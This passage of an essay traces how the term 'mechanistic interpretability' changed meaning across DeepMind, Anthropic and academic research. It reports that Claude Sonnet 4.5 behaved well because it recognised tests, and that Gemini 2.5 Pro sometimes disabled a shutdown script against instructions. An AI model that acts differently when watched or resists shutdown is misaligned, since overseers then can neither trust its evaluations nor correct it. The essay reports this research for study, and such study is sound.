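Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often the model showed misaligned behaviour, or behaviour its developers didn't intend. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference in activations between prompts along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate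 to about 8%.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said bluntly that the ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless in this case and that a simple subtraction had worked. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that one favourable case proves little about a whole research programme. They explain that they drew their conclusions from many projects and chose this one because it was unusually clear.

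The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was less positive. It spent most of 2024 on them, and at first measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations from a given number of dictionary items. The error went down, but nobody knew how low it had to go before the method became useful. The team learned more once it tried concrete tasks. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on dictionary items would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They still think autoencoders are good at revealing things nobody thought to look for. When a researcher already knows which concept to detect or change, probes and steering vectors do better, which fits the results on the *MIB* benchmark.

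The team now tests its work on what it calls proxy tasks. These are objective tasks that researchers can try on today's models and that track a larger goal, such as stopping future models from noticing that they are being tested.

One such investigation examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut down its machine, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions said that the machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without looking at its internals, and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

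The Gemini study uses a method similar to the behavioural test of "is" and "are" that Linzen and colleagues introduced in 2016. Neither study meets either technical definition of "mechanistic", but the Gemini study would still count in the narrow cultural sense because a team from the safety community did it.

### From "and" to "or"

Nanda and colleagues explain the wider scope by separating the two words in the name. Work is mechanistic if it uses a model's internals, and it is interpretability if it aims at understanding. This gives four combinations:

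| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Tracing a circuit | Steering Sonnet 4.5 so that it stops noticing tests |
| Does not use them | Reading a model's written reasoning | Most machine learning |

The team used to work only on research that was both mechanistic and interpretability, but now works on research that is either or both. This scope is wider than any of the four senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish. Even their broadest sense covers only interpretability research, while the team's scope also includes steering a model to control it, which need not explain anything.

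Nanda and colleagues argue in a footnote that a broad definition also describes what the community was already doing. In their view, sparse autoencoders leave far too much error to count as reverse engineering and are more about representations than mechanisms. If they are right, one of the community's best-known techniques never fit the definition in the community's own guides.

In 2022, Nanda called reading an algorithm from a model's weights the gold standard of evidence. But by 2025, he and his colleagues had found that studying internals brings no "inherent rigour", and that methods can mislead whether or not they examine internals.

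The field's remaining common element was its people. Nanda and colleagues write that people who have historically done interpretability work have skills, tools and tastes that transfer to other problems. In the talk, Nanda said the team looks for projects that suit interpretability researchers, and called this a much broader question than whether a project is interpretability research. This makes practical sense because experience with misleading experiments is useful well beyond the study of circuits. But it means the team starts from the researchers' background when choosing work, much as people who use the label in its narrow cultural sense apply it based on that background.

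By 2026, some people on LessWrong thought newcomers needed to be told that "mech interp" had changed meaning. In posts from before 2024, it usually means reverse engineering, which people had since begun to call "ambitious mech interp". The shorter term had come to cover any use of weights or activations to understand, explain or predict a model's behaviour, which is roughly the broad technical sense. So someone who wrote in 2022 that mech interp would expose a deceptive model may have meant that a complete account of the network would expose it, which is a much safer claim than saying a probe would.

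One reader was annoyed to learn that people apply the term to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another confirmed this and pointed to the posters from that year's ICML workshop. Someone also wished that everyone entering the field would read Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper.

### Researchers who still want full understanding

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, replied within days of the DeepMind announcement with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal case for continuing to aim at a full understanding of how networks work. He compared having this understanding to finding a software fault with a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once, rather than by printing a few values. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

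As evidence of progress, Gao compared the team's newer results with the 2022 study of John and Mary. The circuit in that study contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the model's MLP layers. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all of the model's training text instead of over the sentences for one task.

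As Gao acknowledges, the two results are not directly comparable, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 team studied the existing GPT-2. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues lists building models to be understandable from the start as a separate thread of interpretability from the mechanistic one. Even the ambitious programme had therefore moved some way from its original task of explaining networks that were not designed to be interpretable.

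Gao admitted that every existing technique still scored exactly zero on the strictest available measures. He took this as a reason to work towards stronger measures, and wanted the field to reward rigour more. A commenter doubted that the goal made sense, arguing that no person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. The commenter asked why, if ambitious researchers settle for strong but incomplete arguments, their work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

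*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responds to both posts and proposes a way to combine them. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers a person's questions using only this list. To predict well, the assistant has to learn a lot about the whole model, but the person can check its answers one at a time. Most of the understanding would then be in the assistant, unlike the human understanding that Olah and colleagues had in mind when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand.

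Nick Cammarata, a founding figure who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the company Goodfire, also rejoined the ambitious programme. He argued that the field had abandoned the direct study of neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) returned to InceptionV1, the image network from the original Circuits series. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense at the time, and researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata instead blames ordinary flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He reports that with later improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

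Cammarata believes the same holds for language models, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons and would have less need for sparse autoencoders. His hypothesis is compatible with the experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition", which showed that superposition can occur in tiny networks, but not that it explains every confusing neuron in a large one. Even if a network's neurons were readable, researchers would still have to find out how they work together.

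### Anthropic's priorities and the new line

Anthropic changed its research priorities a year after DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also wanted to describe models' thinking at several levels of abstraction, not only in terms of components.

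Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's over how much a model's written reasoning reveals. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues had been pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from it. A year later, Lindsey worried that it was becoming less reliable, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This strengthened the case for looking inside the model, and Anthropic needed tools that inspect activations directly for the more practical goal of catching misbehaviour as it happens and investigating it afterwards.

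Anthropic now says its interpretability team has moved from mapping internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models. One of those methods trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Its description of the team does not include the word "mechanistic", although Anthropic published the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021.

By late 2026 the safety community disagreed about what interpretability was for. DeepMind and Anthropic had turned to nearer-term problems, while Gao and Cammarata defended the older goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, and the organisers of the 2026 ICML workshop had planned a debate between the two approaches.

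The old safety group is now divided over methods. A DeepMind researcher who trains probes and compares them with simple baselines works more like many NLP researchers than like Gao. The pragmatic approach also owes something to academics. Nanda and colleagues thank Been Kim and the Stanford NLP researcher Chris Potts, among others, for making some of the same points earlier.

Socially, though, this division is much milder than the one between the safety community and NLP researchers. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of Gao's post, and Lindsey also gave feedback on the DeepMind post. Neither side wants the other to stop. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious reverse engineering should be one line of research among many, and some of Gao's readers were glad that two large companies were trying different approaches. Unlike the groups that quarrelled over citations in 2023, the participants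 published on the same forums and knew each other's work.

One commenter on the DeepMind post, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, was harsher. The commenter thanked Nanda for changing course openly but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and blamed the community's "genius worship culture" for letting one approach dominate for so long. Another reader worried instead that researchers who only consider plans they expect to work within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, and gave the example of Newton, who could not have said in advance what his mechanics would be used for.

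### Attempts to restore a strict meaning

While some researchers loosened the term, Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, tried to tighten it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they considered defining a science by its culture, as whatever its scientists do, and chose a technical definition instead. A valid explanation must meet four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, states in brief:

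- It is model-level, so it concerns the neural network and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, so it refers to things that really exist inside the model.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use everyday examples to separate the second and third conditions. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" describes a causal process, but the aether does not exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no causal steps.

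The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is a good test case. Its proposed explanation is that the model behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. The explanation is model-level, because Lindsey's team changed the network's own activations, and falsifiable, because subtracting the vector might have left the rate of misbehaviour at 0%.

Whether the explanation is ontic depends on whether the vector represents "this is a test". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information, and if they can misrepresent it. The first two conditions are plausibly met here. To test the third, researchers would need to add the vector during an ordinary conversation and see whether the model treats it as a test. Nanda and colleagues also raise the possibility,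 which they doubt, that the vector contains concepts related to misalignment. In that case, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

The explanation fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it does not describe how the model recognises a test or how that recognition leads it to choose a different action. The experiment is useful but, by this definition, not mechanistic, and the DeepMind team judged its own approach the same way.

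Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the model at every stage, not only in its final answer. Suppose a network adds 1, 2 and 3 by computing 1 + 2 = 3 and then adding the last number. Someone who explains this as computing 2 + 3 = 5 and then adding 1 will always predict the right total. But the network's intermediate result is 3, not 5, so the explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

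Their definition still partly follows the community's habits. They accept that a causal explanation of a whole system, including its prompts and tools, is feasible in principle. They exclude it because the field has settled on explaining models, which they call "a historically contingent fact", citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also accept that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since monitoring a model may require a less exact explanation than guaranteeing its safety. On this point they are closer to the pragmatic researchers than their strict conditions suggest.

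Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, asked researchers who make causal claims to disclose their identification assumptions, rather than deciding which work deserves the name. Identification assumptions are those under which an experiment can settle a causal question. For example, a researcher might disable an attention head, see no drop in performance and conclude that the head does nothing. That conclusion assumes that no other head takes over the job when the first one is disabled.

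Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of research. None had a section on identification assumptions. The papers tended to support a causal claim with a good score on some measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, without stating what would have to be true for the score to support the claim. Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section, and it was common to report scores instead of stating assumptions, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

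This is better evidence that the habit exists than of how common it is, because the sample was deliberately chosen and a paper can discuss its assumptions without giving them a section. The proposed remedy is modest. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, how they identified the effect and what they assumed. They would then test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. A BlackboxNLP paper and a LessWrong post could both meet this standard, whatever their authors call themselves.

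Researchers can also be strict about concepts while using the label broadly. Iwan Williams and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability needs help from philosophers, chose to use the term inclusively.

### The place of explainable AI

Most of the argument about the label concerned the safety community and NLP researchers, with less attention to explainable AI (XAI). In 2025, Lee Sharkey argued on LessWrong that "Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field already had a shared framework. One reply complained that his account left out XAI.

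The complaint has some merit, because XAI researchers had earlier raised concerns now associated with the pragmatic turn. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim urged researchers to evaluate explanations by whether they help people with real tasks, rather than by whether they look convincing. In a 2022 guide, Nanda treated this interest in usefulness as a difference between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind team later narrowed that difference by insisting on practical tests, but it wants to know whether a model is safe, while XAI researchers often want to help a doctor or a loan applicant understand one decision.

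Writers who compare mechanistic interpretability with XAI disagree about where the boundary lies. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) place mechanistic interpretability within XAI. They argue that XAI has tended to explain AI systems piece by piece, and should borrow strategies from the life sciences to discover how the pieces work together. Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka (2025) also treat it as a research programme within XAI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set it apart, and call earlier interpretability "classical (pre-Mechanistic)". That label is a poor fit for the 2021 study of verb agreement by Finlayson and colleagues, which came before most of the safety community's work on language models.

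Both positions can be reasonable because they define XAI differently. If XAI means any attempt to explain what an AI system does, it includes circuits research. If it means the methods that were common around 2018, such as saliency maps, Olah coined his term to distinguish his work from them. Ignorance of XAI's mistakes is harder to excuse under the first definition.

A 2026 position paper treats the two as one field with shared faults. Both have used methods that give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which is at least one candidate for a shared fault. Adebayo and colleagues found this fault in some saliency maps in 2018, and the BlackboxNLP organisers were still warning about it in 2026.

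### How much of the growth is relabelling?

According to one 2026 count, about 100 mechanistic interpretability papers appeared in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. The count must omit many papers, since the ICML workshop alone accepted 93 in 2024. It must have covered only certain venues or used a narrow definition, and either choice affects the growth rate.

Because the label now has a wider meaning, growth in the number of papers that use it is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on the insides of models in one year, and 30 of them use the term "mechanistic interpretability". The next year they publish 111, and all of them use it. A search for the term would find 3.7 times as many papers as the year before (111 / 30), although research had grown by 11%.

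Relabelling on that scale is unlikely, given the crowds at the new workshops and the growth of interpretability at ACL conferences before the name was common there. But some relabelling must have happened, because Nanda placed probes outside the field in a 2022 guide, and by 2026 they were on posters at its main workshop. Relabelling could be separated from real growth by counting the papers that meet a fixed technical criterion each year, such as intervening on activations, with and without the label. The count would also include work by groups that have stopped using the label, which a search for it would miss.
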